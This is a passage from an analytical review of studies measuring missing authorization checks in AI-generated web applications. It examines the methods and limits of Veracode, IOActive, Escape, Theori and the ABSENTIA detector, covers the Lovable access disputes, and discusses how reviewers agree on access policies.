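The claim about small applications therefore rests mostly on Theori's 22 findings, and whether 22 is a small number depends on the comparison. Theori's researchers say they expected more but don't say how many. They acknowledge that they had no human-written versions of the same board and URL shortener. They also had no versions by older models, so the study can't directly show that models have improved.

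The report also doesn't state how the 22 flaws were distributed. They could all be in a handful of builds, or 22 of the 27 builds could have one each, in which case most of the small applications would have an authorization flaw. Theori's result is therefore compatible with that of Deng and colleagues, who found broken access control in 64% of live applications. DryRun's small applications are a less direct comparison, because most of their access-control flaws were missing logins, and Xint has a separate category for authentication failures, with 12 findings in the small builds.

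Theori's best reply is that its researchers looked at the code and saw the checks. According to the first view, models tend not to write the right ownership condition when a casual request for a simple board doesn't mention security, so finding the condition there is evidence against that view. The researchers could make this evidence much stronger by publishing how many ownership checks the 27 builds needed and how many were present. They have the code, and the count would take little time for applications of this size. Calin's applications are already public, so anyone could count the checks in a sample of them.

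Another doubt is whether the scanner can detect authorization flaws, though this applies less to Theori than to Invicti. Theori's scanner uses AI models to read code in context, and Help Net Security's *Theori brings Xint Code to market for large-scale AI code security analysis* (2026) reports the company's claim that it finds business-logic flaws that traditional tools miss. The scanner found 88 authorization flaws in the study, so it can detect at least some of them, but nobody has published how many it overlooked. Theori didn't plant known flaws in the builds or have a person search them independently, so the 22 is best taken as a minimum.

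The scanner also had to determine what each application was supposed to allow. For the URL shortener, it could in principle compare the code with a written specification. But the request for a simple board didn't specify who may edit, delete or read a post, and a scanner that applied a looser rule than the owner intended would report fewer flaws.

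## The view that published rates mean little without a stated access policy

People who hold the third view think most published figures, including Theori's, depend on a guess about the access policy. They object that few publishers say where the checks were supposed to be. They make no claim about whether AI-written backends are safe.

Duarte and colleagues supply most of the reasoning for this view, but they use it to explain why scanners miss authorization flaws, not to criticise anyone's statistics.

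### Why injection is different

The argument starts from SQL injection, which scanners handle fairly well. No application should let a user's input change a database command, so a scanner's developers can write the rule once for each programming language and it will work on programs they have never seen. They list the functions that read user input and the operations that raw input must not reach, and the scanner looks for a path from one to the other.

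Authorization has no equivalent rule because access policies differ between applications. A scanner that checks only the invoice endpoint's code must return the same result for the billing service and the housing cooperative, so it will be wrong about one of them.

A detector without the policy can therefore either report nothing or guess. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static scanners, mostly report nothing, and neither found any of the 30 access-control flaws in Duarte and colleagues' test. Both have some authorization rules, but these only check for a framework's usual guard, not whether it is the right one. If such a scanner reports no missing checks, the application could still lack some or all of them.

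The simplest guess is that every endpoint needs a check. Let p be the share of endpoints that the policy protects and m the omission rate. If the open endpoints have no checks, a tool that flags every unchecked endpoint will flag this share of the total:

flagged share = p × m + (1 − p)

For the billing service (p = 4/6, m = 1/4), this again gives 50%. If the developer adds the missing check, the tool still flags 33%. If the developer instead leaves the flaw in place and adds six public help pages, the figure rises to 75%, although the invoices are no less safe. The result mostly depends on how much of the application is public.

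Duarte and colleagues list some better guesses from earlier research. A detector can look for an owner in the database schema and assume that only the owner may access the record, but this would flag correct code at the cooperative. It can also compare similar endpoints and report any that differ. This catches a PDF download that lacks the check its neighbours have, but probably misses the problem if the author left the check out everywhere, because no endpoint would differ.

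An AI auditor that reads the whole application can guess the intended access rules more accurately, because table names, page text and other endpoints give clues to what the owner wanted. But it is still guessing, and a published total rarely comes with a list of the rules the auditor assumed.

### Veracode's 45% and 56%

The most quoted figures on AI-written code come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) found security flaws in 45% of code samples. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56%, which is a failure rate of 44%.

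Both figures come from 80 small tasks. In each one, Veracode's researchers removed part of a function, put a comment there describing what the missing code should do, and asked a model to fill it in. They then ran the company's own static scanner on the result. There are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses:

- SQL injection (CWE-89)
- cross-site scripting (CWE-80)
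- log injection, in which a user's input can forge entries in a log (CWE-117)
- weak cryptographic algorithms (CWE-327)

None of these concerns authorization. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) still has the same four CWE numbers, and the company's summary of the July results lists the same four weaknesses.

In the *GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode says it chose weaknesses for which a plain task description allows both a safe and an unsafe solution, and which its scanner could detect accurately without manual review. Veracode says path manipulation (CWE-73) fails the first condition because a model can't know which file paths are legitimate in a particular application. The same reasoning would exclude a missing ownership check. This is a sensible way to design a benchmark, but it avoids the problem that the third view describes, so the results can't be used for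 authorization.

One of the sample tasks makes this concrete. Slightly simplified, it is:

```python
def get_user_data(user_id):
    conn = sqlite3.connect(os.environ['DB_URI'])
    cursor = conn.cursor()
    # to do: fetch the row in 'users' with this id
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

A model avoids SQL injection here if it writes:

```python
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
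```

This is the same kind of query as the faulty one in the invoice API. In Veracode's task it is fine, because the function belongs to a short script that reads a user number from the keyboard and has no login or caller. If a developer put the same function behind a web endpoint, any customer might be able to read any other customer's details. The benchmark would count the code as secure in both cases.

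The overall pass rate also depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode picked. In 2026, models passed 83% of the SQL injection tasks and 87% of the cryptography tasks, but only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of the log injection tasks. (These rates average about 49%, while the published overall rate is 56%, even though each weakness has the same number of tasks. The reason is unclear, but the averages may cover different sets of models.) The 56% rate is compatible with models failing or passing every authorization task. If Veracode added 20 such tasks to the existing 80, the overall rate would fall to about 45% if models failed them all and rise to about 65% if they passed them all.

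The differences between the results for the four weaknesses give some indirect support to the idea that missing context causes trouble. Veracode points out that the safe form of a database query is the right choice whatever the rest of the program does. To prevent cross-site scripting, however, a model has to know which variables hold user input, and the tasks show it only one function. Writing an ownership check requires even more context, because the model has to know what the application's owner wants. This is a reason to expect trouble with authorization, but the results don't measure how often it occurs.

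Press coverage can easily lose this distinction. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) notes Veracode's commercial interest and explains that the company tested bare models, without agents or human review. But it also calls the benchmark "the measured floor under the anecdotes", and one of those anecdotes is about vibe-coding platforms leaking live projects. Such a leak is more likely to involve access control than log injection, so Veracode's tasks can't provide a floor for it. The usual description of the failures as "OWASP Top 10" vulnerabilities can also mislead, because broken access control is first on that list and readers may reasonably assume that Veracode tested for it.

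### IOActive's 730 prompts

The security consultancy IOActive published a broader study, *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), in May 2026. Flood, a consultant at the firm, gave 730 prompts to 27 configurations of models and coding tools, producing 19,710 samples. The prompts contained no security terms, and 72 automated detectors scored the code without running it. Flood reports that 31.6% of the samples were fully vulnerable.

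That total covers everything from container settings to mobile apps, so on its own it doesn't show how often authorization checks are missing. Unlike Veracode, Flood has a category called broken access control, and in Ruby 50 of its 54 samples were vulnerable (92.6%). Flood concludes that "Rails-style applications lack proper authorization checks" (Rails is the main web framework for Ruby).

The 54 samples come from only two prompts, since each prompt went to all 27 configurations. Flood also doesn't explain what the detector accepts as a check, and this matters a lot in Rails, where a developer could protect an invoice in either of these ways:

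```ruby
# a permission function decides
invoice = Invoice.find(params[:id])
authorize invoice

# the query covers only the caller's own invoices
invoice = current_user.invoices.find(params[:id])
```

A detector that searches for `authorize` would wrongly count the second version as vulnerable, while one that accepts any mention of `current_user` would pass code that only greets the user by name. Flood says that IOActive has published its detectors and the generated code, so someone could check which rule it used. Until then, the 92.6% is hard to interpret.

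OWASP's broken access control category covers much more than missing authorization checks. The security website AppSec Santa tested 522 AI-written samples and counted 65 findings in this category, more than in any other. Most were path traversal or server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests on their behalf, so the 65 should not be read as a count of missing authorization checks.

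There are other reasons to be careful with IOActive's numbers. Broken access control isn't in Flood's list of the 25 worst categories across all languages, although its rate in Ruby would tie for third place and the last entry is at 46.9%. Perhaps the models did much better in other languages, or perhaps the list is incomplete. Flood also gives the vulnerability rate for Python as 33.7%, 43.4% and 60.5% in different parts of the paper. One of the highest rates, 96.3%, is for "Insecure Auth", an ambiguous label for a category that Flood describes in terms of login bypasses and weak passwords, which are authentication problems.

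### Escape's 5,600 applications

Escape, which sells security scanners, tested live applications instead of samples. Its *Methodology* describes a scan of about 5,600 public applications from vibe-coding platforms, mostly Lovable. Escape reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 instances of personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers.

This scan could detect some missing authorization checks. Many Lovable applications keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service that lets the browser query the database directly. The browser identifies itself with an anonymous token, which anyone can copy from the page's code. Row-level security (RLS) protects the data with rules that limit which rows each user can read or change. If the owner of a billing service never sets up those rules, a stranger with the anonymous token may be able to download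 every invoice.

Escape's researchers collected the tokens and database addresses from the pages and tested whether the data was open. To confirm a suspected flaw, they repeated the request without a token or with altered headers. In effect, they applied a policy of their own, which in the notation of the first section is:

permitted(stranger, r) is false for every record r that looks private.

That policy doesn't cover whether one logged-in customer may read another's invoices. A scanner needs at least two accounts to test for this, and Escape's researchers say only that they "attempted" to have an agent register an account automatically. They also note that most of the vulnerabilities they found were reachable without logging in. This may be typical of vibe-coded applications, but a scan conducted mostly from outside would also produce that result.

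Dividing the 2,000 vulnerabilities by the 5,600 applications doesn't show how often applications lack authorization checks. One application may have ten vulnerabilities and another none, and some of the 2,000 are other kinds of flaw. 5,600 may also be the wrong divisor, because Escape's scanner identified only 1,280 API services behind those applications and may have had no backend to test for many of them.

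### What the headline figures cover

| Report and headline figure | Sample | Detector | Could it register a missing authorization check? | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, 2025: 45% of samples fail | 80 fill-in tasks, over 100 models | the company's static scanner | no | how often models write four other kinds of flaw |
| Veracode, 2026: 56% pass | the same 80 tasks, newer models | the same scanner | no | that this rate has hardly changed in a year |
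| Flood (IOActive), 2026: 31.6% fully vulnerable | 730 prompts, 27 configurations | 72 static detectors | perhaps, in one category whose rule Flood doesn't explain | a general score for the prompts, with almost nothing on authorization |
| Escape: over 2,000 vulnerabilities | about 5,600 live applications, mostly from Lovable | a passive scan, mostly without logging in | yes, if strangers can reach the data; rarely, if only other users can | that open databases and similar flaws occur in real applications, but not how often checks are missing |

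### Two replies

One reply is that many access policies are obvious. A researcher who finds private invoices or medical records open to the public doesn't need the owner to confirm that strangers shouldn't read them. This reply works for much of what Escape found, for the endpoints in DryRun's test that let anyone delete data, and for the simplest ownership checks, which Xint calls "the straightforward cases".

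The reply is weaker where the users know each other. Organisations differ on whether colleagues may see one another's expense claims, or whether a teacher may open another teacher's class list, and an outsider can easily guess wrong. Obvious cases also help more with finding flaws than with calculating an omission rate, which requires someone to apply the policy to every endpoint.

A researcher could avoid this problem by measuring something narrower, such as the share of endpoints returning personal data that will return it to someone who isn't logged in. The resulting rate would be meaningful because the policy behind it fits in one sentence and few people would dispute it. It wouldn't cover Bob reading Alice's invoice, but readers would know that. Holders of the third view have no good reason to object, since they ask for a stated rule, not a complete one. Duarte and colleagues' tool already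 works somewhat like this. It reports each finding with the rule it inferred for that endpoint, such as "only the account that owns an invoice may read it", and a reviewer can reject the rule. Benchmarks go further and fix the policy before the AI writes any code.

The other reply is that a lower bound is still informative. Escape's researchers call their results "lower-bound estimates" because they avoided aggressive tests on live sites and kept only the findings they could confirm with high confidence. If 80% of their 2,000 findings were real, those applications had at least 1,600 vulnerabilities. That would be enough to show that such flaws are more than a curiosity, even without stated access policies.

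But the bound applies only to the applications in the sample. Escape's researchers found many of theirs through a public launch directory and Reddit, and they acknowledge that these sources favour applications whose owners promote them. Private applications might be better or worse. The reply also fails for Veracode's figures, because a test with no authorization tasks gives a lower bound of zero.

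Lower bounds are also a poor basis for comparisons. Suppose a scanner finds open data in 20% of the applications from one platform and 10% of those from another. The second platform could still be worse if the scanner misses more of the open data there. This could easily happen with Escape's data, because the researchers designed part of their scanner around how Lovable connects to Supabase and had far fewer applications from other platforms. For the same reason, a lower bound can't show whether newer models omit fewer checks than older ones, or whether AI omits more than human programmers.

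## Whether a check was intended, and why reviewers disagree

Most people who ask an AI for an application never write down its access policy, and professional developers often don't either, so anyone who wants to state the policy first has to find out what it is. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), web applications rarely come with a documented policy, and the source code is often the only real specification.

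An authorization flaw is a mismatch between the policy and the code, so an auditor who works out the policy entirely from the code will never find one. The auditor has to work out the policy from something other than the check in question.

### Where to look for the policy

The table below applies six possible sources to the invoice API and to a harder case, a planning tool in which teams share a workspace. Each task in the tool has an author and belongs to a workspace.

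| Source | May Bob read the invoice of Alice, another customer? | May Bob edit a task that Alice, his teammate, wrote? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | "Customers can see their invoices" suggests no | "Teams can manage their tasks" excludes other teams but leaves this open |
| A specification | no, if it lists a refusal for other accounts | often requires only that the caller log in |
| The data model | invoices have an `account_id`, which suggests no | tasks have an `author_id` and a `workspace_id`, which suggest different rules |
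| The interface | the page lists only the customer's own invoices, which suggests no | a missing edit button could reflect a rule or just a tidy page |
| Neighbouring endpoints | `PUT` and `DELETE` compare accounts, which suggests no | if `DELETE` requires the author and `PUT` any member, the difference may be deliberate |
| The owner's word | no | whatever the owner decides, perhaps for the first time |

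All six sources agree about the invoice, but about the workspace they agree only that outsiders should not have access. Two auditors can both read the workspace code correctly and still disagree, because one who treats a task's author as its owner will report a flaw and one who treats the workspace as the owner won't. Nobody has published a count of how many vibe-coded applications resemble the billing service and how many the workspace.

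The prompt is the earliest record of what the owner wanted, but code that follows it can still be judged vulnerable. Deng and colleagues traced nine of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to "insecure instructions", where the agent did exactly what it was told. In one project, the instruction file included an instruction to disguise a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and store the result in the public code. The researchers counted this as a vulnerability even though the owner had asked for it. Reviewers could similarly disagree about whether an invoice page that anyone can edit is vulnerable if the owner asked for it.

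A written specification is more precise, but it can be wrong. One example comes from von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, who built a tool that writes security benchmarks automatically. They tried it on an existing benchmark whose specification for a login service ended with these lines:

```yaml
security:
  - bearerAuth: []
```

In this position, the setting applies to every endpoint that doesn't override it, so it requires a login token even at `/register`, where new users sign up and don't yet have one. A person would see at once that this was a mistake, but the tool followed the setting as written and generated a test that required the token. A count based on the same file would report a missing login check in every version of the service that lets new users register.

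Checks on neighbouring endpoints can be strong evidence of whether an endpoint was meant to have one. In 2023 the maintainers of Apache InLong, a platform for moving data between systems, fixed a flaw that let users delete other users' data sources. They added a check to the functions for deleting, stopping and restarting a source, but overlooked a related function, `forceDelete`. When Liu and colleagues asked AI models to repair the original flaw, many of the models also protected `forceDelete` without being asked to. The researchers confirmed that an attack on `forceDelete` worked and reported it. The maintainers confirmed that the function should have had the check and released a fix in June 2026, more than three years after the first one.

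### Official repairs that shut out legitimate users

Liu and colleagues' study also shows why code is a poor record of intent. They collected 46 real access-control flaws from six open-source applications and wrote two tests for each. One attempts the attack, and the other checks that people who should have access still have it. They ran both tests on the maintainers' repairs and on the AI-written ones. Five of the maintainers' 46 repairs failed at least one test, and three of those five broke legitimate use.

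Two of these three were in OpenEMR, a medical records system. In the first case, a patient could open another patient's appointment by changing its number. The official repair looked up the requested appointment in a list of the patient's own. Simplified, it was:

```php
$found = array_search($id, $own_appointments);
if (!$found) { exit; }
```

The function `array_search` returns the position of a match. PHP counts positions from 0 and treats 0 as false, so the repair blocked patients' access to whichever of their own appointments came first in the list. The mistake stayed in the code for nearly two years.

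In the second case, receptionists could view and change prescriptions. The repair checked for a permission named `prescriptions`, but OpenEMR's internal name for that permission was `rx`, so physicians lost access along with the receptionists. After about two months, a user complained that physicians couldn't fill in prescriptions, and the maintainers corrected the name the next day.

Liu and colleagues judge that both repairs aimed at the right rule and implemented it badly, so the evidence doesn't show that the maintainers didn't know their own policy. The third repair, in the note-taking application Usememos, broke legitimate use because it called a faulty helper function. These cases show that an auditor can't simply read the policy from the code, even where a maintainer has just written a check to enforce it. For example, an auditor who relied on OpenEMR's code in April 2023 would have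 wrongly concluded that physicians weren't supposed to write prescriptions.

The AI-written repairs give a rough idea of how hard it is to infer the rule. Of the 2,735 repairs that the researchers could apply and build, 23% enforced a wrong or incomplete rule, while only 6% put the check in the wrong place. Letting the models open any file, rather than only those the official repair changed, reduced the share with a faulty rule from 32% to 18%, so the rest of an application evidently contains much information about its policy. But the models had an easier job than an auditor, because they were given a description of each flaw and so knew at least one thing the policy forbade.

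### When the owner's answer changes

Even the owner's statement may not settle whether a check was intended. One example is the April 2026 dispute over Lovable, a platform that builds applications from prompts.

A researcher known as weezerOSINT found that anyone with a free Lovable account could read the source code and AI chats of other people's projects. Xakep's *В Lovable нашли баг, дающий доступ к чужим чатам* (2026) reports that Lovable first denied a leak, saying the projects were public and their code was visible on purpose. The company then apologised and gave a longer explanation.

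Originally, every project on Lovable's free plan was public, and "public" covered the code and the chats. Lovable later realised that many users thought it covered only the finished application, and according to Techzine, the company accepted that this was an understandable reading. In December 2025, Lovable made new projects private by default. It also blocked access to the chats of public projects, but an update in February 2026 accidentally restored it.

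The company's rules therefore allowed strangers to read a public project's chat at first but not later, and many users may never have wanted to allow this. A study that counts the open chats as a flaw has to choose which date's rules to apply and decide whether the platform or the project's creator sets the policy.

The people who screened the reports faced the same problem. Lovable receives vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company whose triagers decide which reports to pass on. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), researchers reported the open chats from 22 February onwards, and the triagers closed every report without passing it on because Lovable's documentation still described the chats as intentionally visible. If this account is right, the triagers correctly applied a written policy that was out of date. HackerOne declined to comment until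 it had finished an internal review. A single incident can't show how often triagers misjudge access-control reports, but it shows that a closed report is weak evidence that the access was intended.

The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* (2026) reports that the researcher also sent the same request for two projects by the same developer. The server refused access to the one created in April 2026 but returned all the source code of the older one. He concluded that Lovable had added ownership checks for new projects only. However, new projects were private by default by then, and the older one may still have been public. If so, the server was applying the same rule to both projects, and the results differed because their visibility settings were different.

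### Intended, exploitable, and whose job

Reviewers who disagree about a missing check may be answering different questions: whether the owner meant to allow the access, whether an outsider can get in, or who should have prevented it. In the Lovable dispute, nobody doubted that the requests worked. People argued about what "public" meant, and later about why nobody had acted on the reports.

A large scan of Lovable applications shows that the first two questions can have very different answers. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that the German security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 projects that used the database service Supabase, and that 24,664 of them (71%) returned records to a visitor who hadn't logged in. That figure presumably includes restaurant menus and blog posts that were meant to be public. The firm also found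 readable email addresses on 7,403 sites, or about 21%. This is a better indication of unintended access, although a club might publish its members' addresses on purpose. Some sites also exposed passport records, which hardly any owner would publish deliberately.

In other cases the check was clearly intended, and people disagree only about who is responsible for the failure. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* covers an education application whose access check was reversed, so it blocked logged-in users and admitted visitors who weren't logged in. The application exposed more than 18,000 user records. Lovable replied that it offers a free security scan before publication and that developers decide whether to follow the scan's recommendations.

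That reply assumes that the scan can recognise the problem. Matt Palmer, who works for Lovable's competitor Replit, disputed this in 2025 after he and a colleague found exposed user data in 170 of 1,645 Lovable applications. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports Palmer's claim that Lovable first told him there was no issue with the flaw, later catalogued as CVE-2025-48757. Lovable then introduced a scanner, but Palmer complained that it only checked whether a database had any row-level rule, not whether the rule suited the application (quoted in Tangermann, *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"*). A rule that lets everyone read everything would pass such a scan.

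Deng and colleagues describe the problem as "responsibility misalignment". The agent makes most of the design decisions, but the user remains responsible for security and often can't judge whether the code is secure. This matters for deciding who should fix the problem, but it shouldn't affect an omission rate, which should count any check that the policy requires and the application lacks, regardless of who is to blame.

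### How often reviewers agree

Researchers often measure agreement between two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 endpoints flawed and agree on 82 of the 100. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.

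Deng and colleagues report a high kappa, 0.87, between the two people who reviewed the final candidates in the audit of 200 deployed applications. The reviewers judged whether each candidate was exploitable, how severe it was and which OWASP category it belonged to, but the paper doesn't specify which of these judgments the kappa covers. They kept 92% of the candidates, which puts chance agreement on exploitability at about 86%, so if the kappa covers exploitability, they agreed on roughly 98% of the candidates. If it covers the category, it shows that they classified flaws similarly, but not how often they agreed that a candidate was a flaw. A second kappa, of 0.82, covers their labels for how each flaw arose.

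The 0.87 probably overstates how well people would agree on unfiltered cases. An AI agent had already discarded 838 of the 2,125 candidates, probably including the doubtful ones, on which reviewers are most likely to differ. Suppose the reviewers had judged those 838 as well, called half of them flaws and agreed on 75% of them. If the 0.87 is for exploitability, kappa for the full set would have been about 0.70. (Had the agent discarded only obvious false alarms, kappa for the full set would have been higher than 0.87, so the direction depends on what it removed.)

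The two reviewers also started from the same audit reports, which described the supposed flaws. If a report was based on the assumption that only a task's author may edit the task, both reviewers could accept that assumption and agree perfectly, even though the owner had never made such a rule.

Von Arx and colleagues published agreement figures for a different set of questions. Three of them and a co-worker examined 12 benchmark scenarios and the automatically written attacks that went with them. The figures are plain percentages, and they fit the share of items on which all four people gave the same verdict (22.58%, for example, is 7 of 31 attacks). Assuming that reading and yes-or-no verdicts, the agreement expected by chance is a⁴ + (1 − a)⁴, where a is the share of "yes" verdicts.

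| Question | "Yes" verdicts | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the specification unambiguous? | 79% | 50% | 39% |
| Does the attack have the right CWE label? | 81% | 81% | 44% |
| Is the attack sound overall? | 97% | 87% | 88% |
| Would the attack catch most versions of the flaw? | 71% | 23% | 26% |

The 23% agreement in the last row is no better than chance, so the reviewers had no shared idea of when an attack was thorough enough. The figure looks low partly because it is hard to get four people to agree. The 87% agreement on soundness is also no better than chance, because the reviewers called almost every attack sound. Only the CWE labels show clear agreement beyond chance.

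None of these questions is about whether access was intended. The closest is whether the specification was ambiguous, and the four reviewers were unanimous on that in only three of six scenarios. Six scenarios are too few for a firm conclusion, but these had specifications written for a benchmark, and most vibe-coded applications have no specification.

Liu and colleagues provide one more hint that the rule itself is the hardest part to judge. Three doctoral students labelled 108 faulty AI-written repairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with an AI's labels. Kappa was 1.00 for whether a repair covered every affected place and 0.78, the lowest of four figures, for whether it enforced the right rule. These figures measure how well the AI matched the majority, not how often the students agreed with each other.

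### Settling a disputed case

It is most useful to write the policy before anyone judges the code. Three rules are enough for the team workspace: any member may edit any task, only the task's author or the workspace's manager may delete it, and guests may only read. Under these rules Bob may edit Alice's task, so a scanner that reports this has raised a false alarm. If the application is already online, the auditor can ask the owner who is meant to have access before revealing any findings, because an owner who has just heard about a leak has a reason to call the access intended.

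The reviewers should then get the policy and the code, but not each other's verdicts, the detector's report or any indication of whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Their sample should include endpoints the detector didn't flag, so they can't assume every case is a flaw. A kappa for the single question of whether a required check is missing, calculated before any filtering or discussion, would be much more informative than the figures available now.

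Some cases will remain unresolved, and a study should report them as undetermined. Suppose an application has 40 places that clearly need a check, 8 of which lack one, and another 10 unchecked places where no source shows whether the owner wanted a check. The omission rate is 20% (8/40) if none of the 10 needed a check, and 36% (18/50) if they all did. Publishing both rates and a list of the 10 places would show readers how much the result depends on guesses about intent.

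## What can be found by reading the code

Once an auditor has settled on an access policy, a program can read the source code to find the endpoints that break it. This doesn't require a running copy of the application or any test accounts, and in principle it can cover every endpoint. These programs range from scanners with fixed rules to AI agents that work out what each endpoint was meant to allow, and they differ greatly in how many missing checks they find.

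### Rules that look for a guard

The input tracing that works for SQL injection doesn't help with the invoice query, because the invoice number passes safely from the request to the database in both the faulty and the repaired versions. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) gives a clearer example, a line that deletes the table of all users if the caller is an administrator. The database command contains no user input, so a tool that traces input would report no problem even if the administrator check were removed.

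The authorization rules in static scanners therefore test whether the code contains a familiar kind of guard. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, has such a rule for C#. According to GitHub's *Predicate hasInsecureDirectObjectReference*, it reports a method that modifies a resource chosen by a user-supplied ID but "does not check anything based on the current user". The examples in GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* show three acceptable guards for editing a comment: comparing its author with the caller, asking an authorization service, and restricting the method to administrators. A rule in OeditusCredo, a code checker for the Elixir language, has a simpler example, in which fetching a record by its ID is bad unless a call to `authorize!` follows.

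A rule like this can be wrong in both directions. It may flag code that needs no check, and the documentation of Semgrep gives an example from a web shop, where `/order/1337` needs an ownership check and `/article/1234` doesn't. It may also miss a flaw. If a scanner accepts any test of the current user as a guard, it won't report this code, although Bob can still read Alice's invoice:

```python
if current_user.is_suspended:
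    abort(403)
return db.one("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", id)
```

A scanner may also fail to recognise an existing authorization check. In a GitHub bug report, a developer complained that CodeQL kept flagging functions that his own authorization attribute protected. The reply was that general rules could hardly recognise a custom system like his.

Yang and colleagues found that Semgrep's warnings did little to distinguish vulnerable endpoints from fixed ones. They collected 69 endpoints as they were before and after the developers fixed an access-control flaw, and ran Semgrep on both versions with rules for broken access control and unguarded routes. Averaged over the repositories, Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the fixed ones.

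In Duarte and colleagues' test, Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the vulnerable code, but only 66 concerned the right file or route and none described the known flaw, so it scored zero. CodeQL also scored zero, but its result is less informative because its rule for insecure direct object references covers only C#, and the 30 flaws are in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. Someone could write similar rules for those languages, and they would probably catch some endpoints that have no guard at all.

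### Inferring the rule from consistency

An older idea is to take the policy from the application's own habits, by comparing similar endpoints and reporting any that differ.

Son and colleagues' tool, RoleCast, applies this idea to web applications written in PHP and JSP, a Java technology. It first finds every operation that changes the database and the conditions that decide whether the operation runs. It keeps only the conditions whose failure quickly ends the program, as a failed permission test usually does. It then groups the code by likely user role, because an administrator's page and a customer's page need different checks. To do this, it assumes that developers put the pages for different roles in different files. If at least half the paths in a group test the same variable, such as one recording that the caller is an administrator, RoleCast reports the paths that don't.

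In 11 applications, RoleCast found 13 unknown vulnerabilities and raised only three false alarms. It would have raised 34 without the grouping by role. But it has two major limitations. Son and colleagues left out operations that only read data, because many of those are public by design, so RoleCast can't detect that one user can read another's invoice. It also identifies which variables the code tests but not how the code tests them, so it misses incorrect checks.

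For AI-written code, the bigger problem is that the comparison stops working once the agent has left out more than half of the checks. Suppose ten endpoints change invoices, all ten require a login, and all ten should compare accounts. If two lack the comparison, the other eight reveal the rule and the tool reports the two. If eight lack it, the comparison looks like an oddity, the login looks like the whole policy, and the tool reports nothing. With a threshold of one half and a true omission rate of m, the tool measures:

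- m, if m is at most 50%
- 0, if m is more than 50%

The worst applications would therefore get the cleanest reports. (If the endpoints don't test anything, not even a login, RoleCast reports every one that changes the database. That avoids the silence, but it amounts to guessing that all of them need a check.)

Omissions seem to cluster, even in established projects. Yang and colleagues examined 227 endpoints that shared a file with a known flaw. They read the 37 for which their tool's confidence was highest and found that 24 repeated the known flaw. An agent that omitted the ownership check from one invoice endpoint may well have omitted it from the next.

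The tool in Near and Jackson's *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications using a Catalog of Access Control* compares an application with a fixed catalogue of common access patterns rather than with neighbouring code. A person first matches each type of record to a type in the catalogue. This can work even if no endpoint has a check, but only because the person has supplied part of the policy.

### ABSENTIA: inferring a rule for each endpoint

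Duarte and colleagues' tool, ABSENTIA, uses AI agents to infer what each endpoint should guarantee. It begins by mapping the application. One agent works out which framework and database the application uses and how it controls who may see which records, for example by ownership or by role. Two more agents read the routing code and write search patterns for that application, and an ordinary program then applies them. The resulting map links each endpoint to the code that handles it, including its database queries and any declared authorization checks.

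A separate agent then examines each endpoint. It first lists the properties that the endpoint should guarantee, then looks for the code that enforces each one, and finally tries to describe a request that violates the property but that the server would accept. For the first version of the invoice API, such a request would be Bob logging in and asking for `/invoices/41`. If the agent can describe such a request, it reports the flaw along with the property and the relevant lines of code. If the code enforces the property, the agent reports nothing. No agent sends the request, because ABSENTIA only reads source code.

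To test the tool, the researchers built BAC-BENCH, a benchmark of 30 access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. Maintainers published all the flaws between July 2025 and June 2026, and each comes with the code before and after the fix. A detector gets full credit only if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and does not report it in the fixed one. An AI judge decided whether a report matched the flaw, and a security researcher who repeated 85 of these decisions agreed with 81 of them.

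| Detector | Flaws found, of 30 | Found, and silent on the fixed version | Average reports per codebase | Reports confirmed by an AI verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 | not given | not tested |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 | 213 | not tested |
| Agent told to audit the whole codebase | 3 | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| Map, with one agent per endpoint | 18 | not given | 119 | 41% |
| ABSENTIA, including the search for a forbidden request | 19 | 17 | 77 | 51% |

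All three AI configurations used the same model, MiniMax-2.5, so the jump from 3 to 18 comes from dividing up the work. The agent that audited everything could take 200 turns but used only 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it judged the audit complete. Published rates that rely on telling an agent to look through a codebase may therefore be too low, although these applications are far larger than most vibe-coded ones.

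ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. In three cases the endpoint wasn't on the map, and in the other eight an agent read the right code but didn't report the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 flaws whose endpoints were on the map, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5.

False alarms matter just as much for measuring a rate. The verifier, Claude Opus 4.8, checked a sample of the reports against the code and confirmed 51%. One author then reviewed 100 of the verifier's decisions on two configurations without seeing its answers. Only 73 of the 100 were about authorization according to both the reviewer and the verifier. Among these, the reviewer confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's reports, while the verifier confirmed 50%. The reviewer confirmed a similar share, 43%, of the reports from the version that didn't search for a forbidden request. That search cut the number of reports by about a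 third, but it is unclear whether the remaining ones were more reliable.

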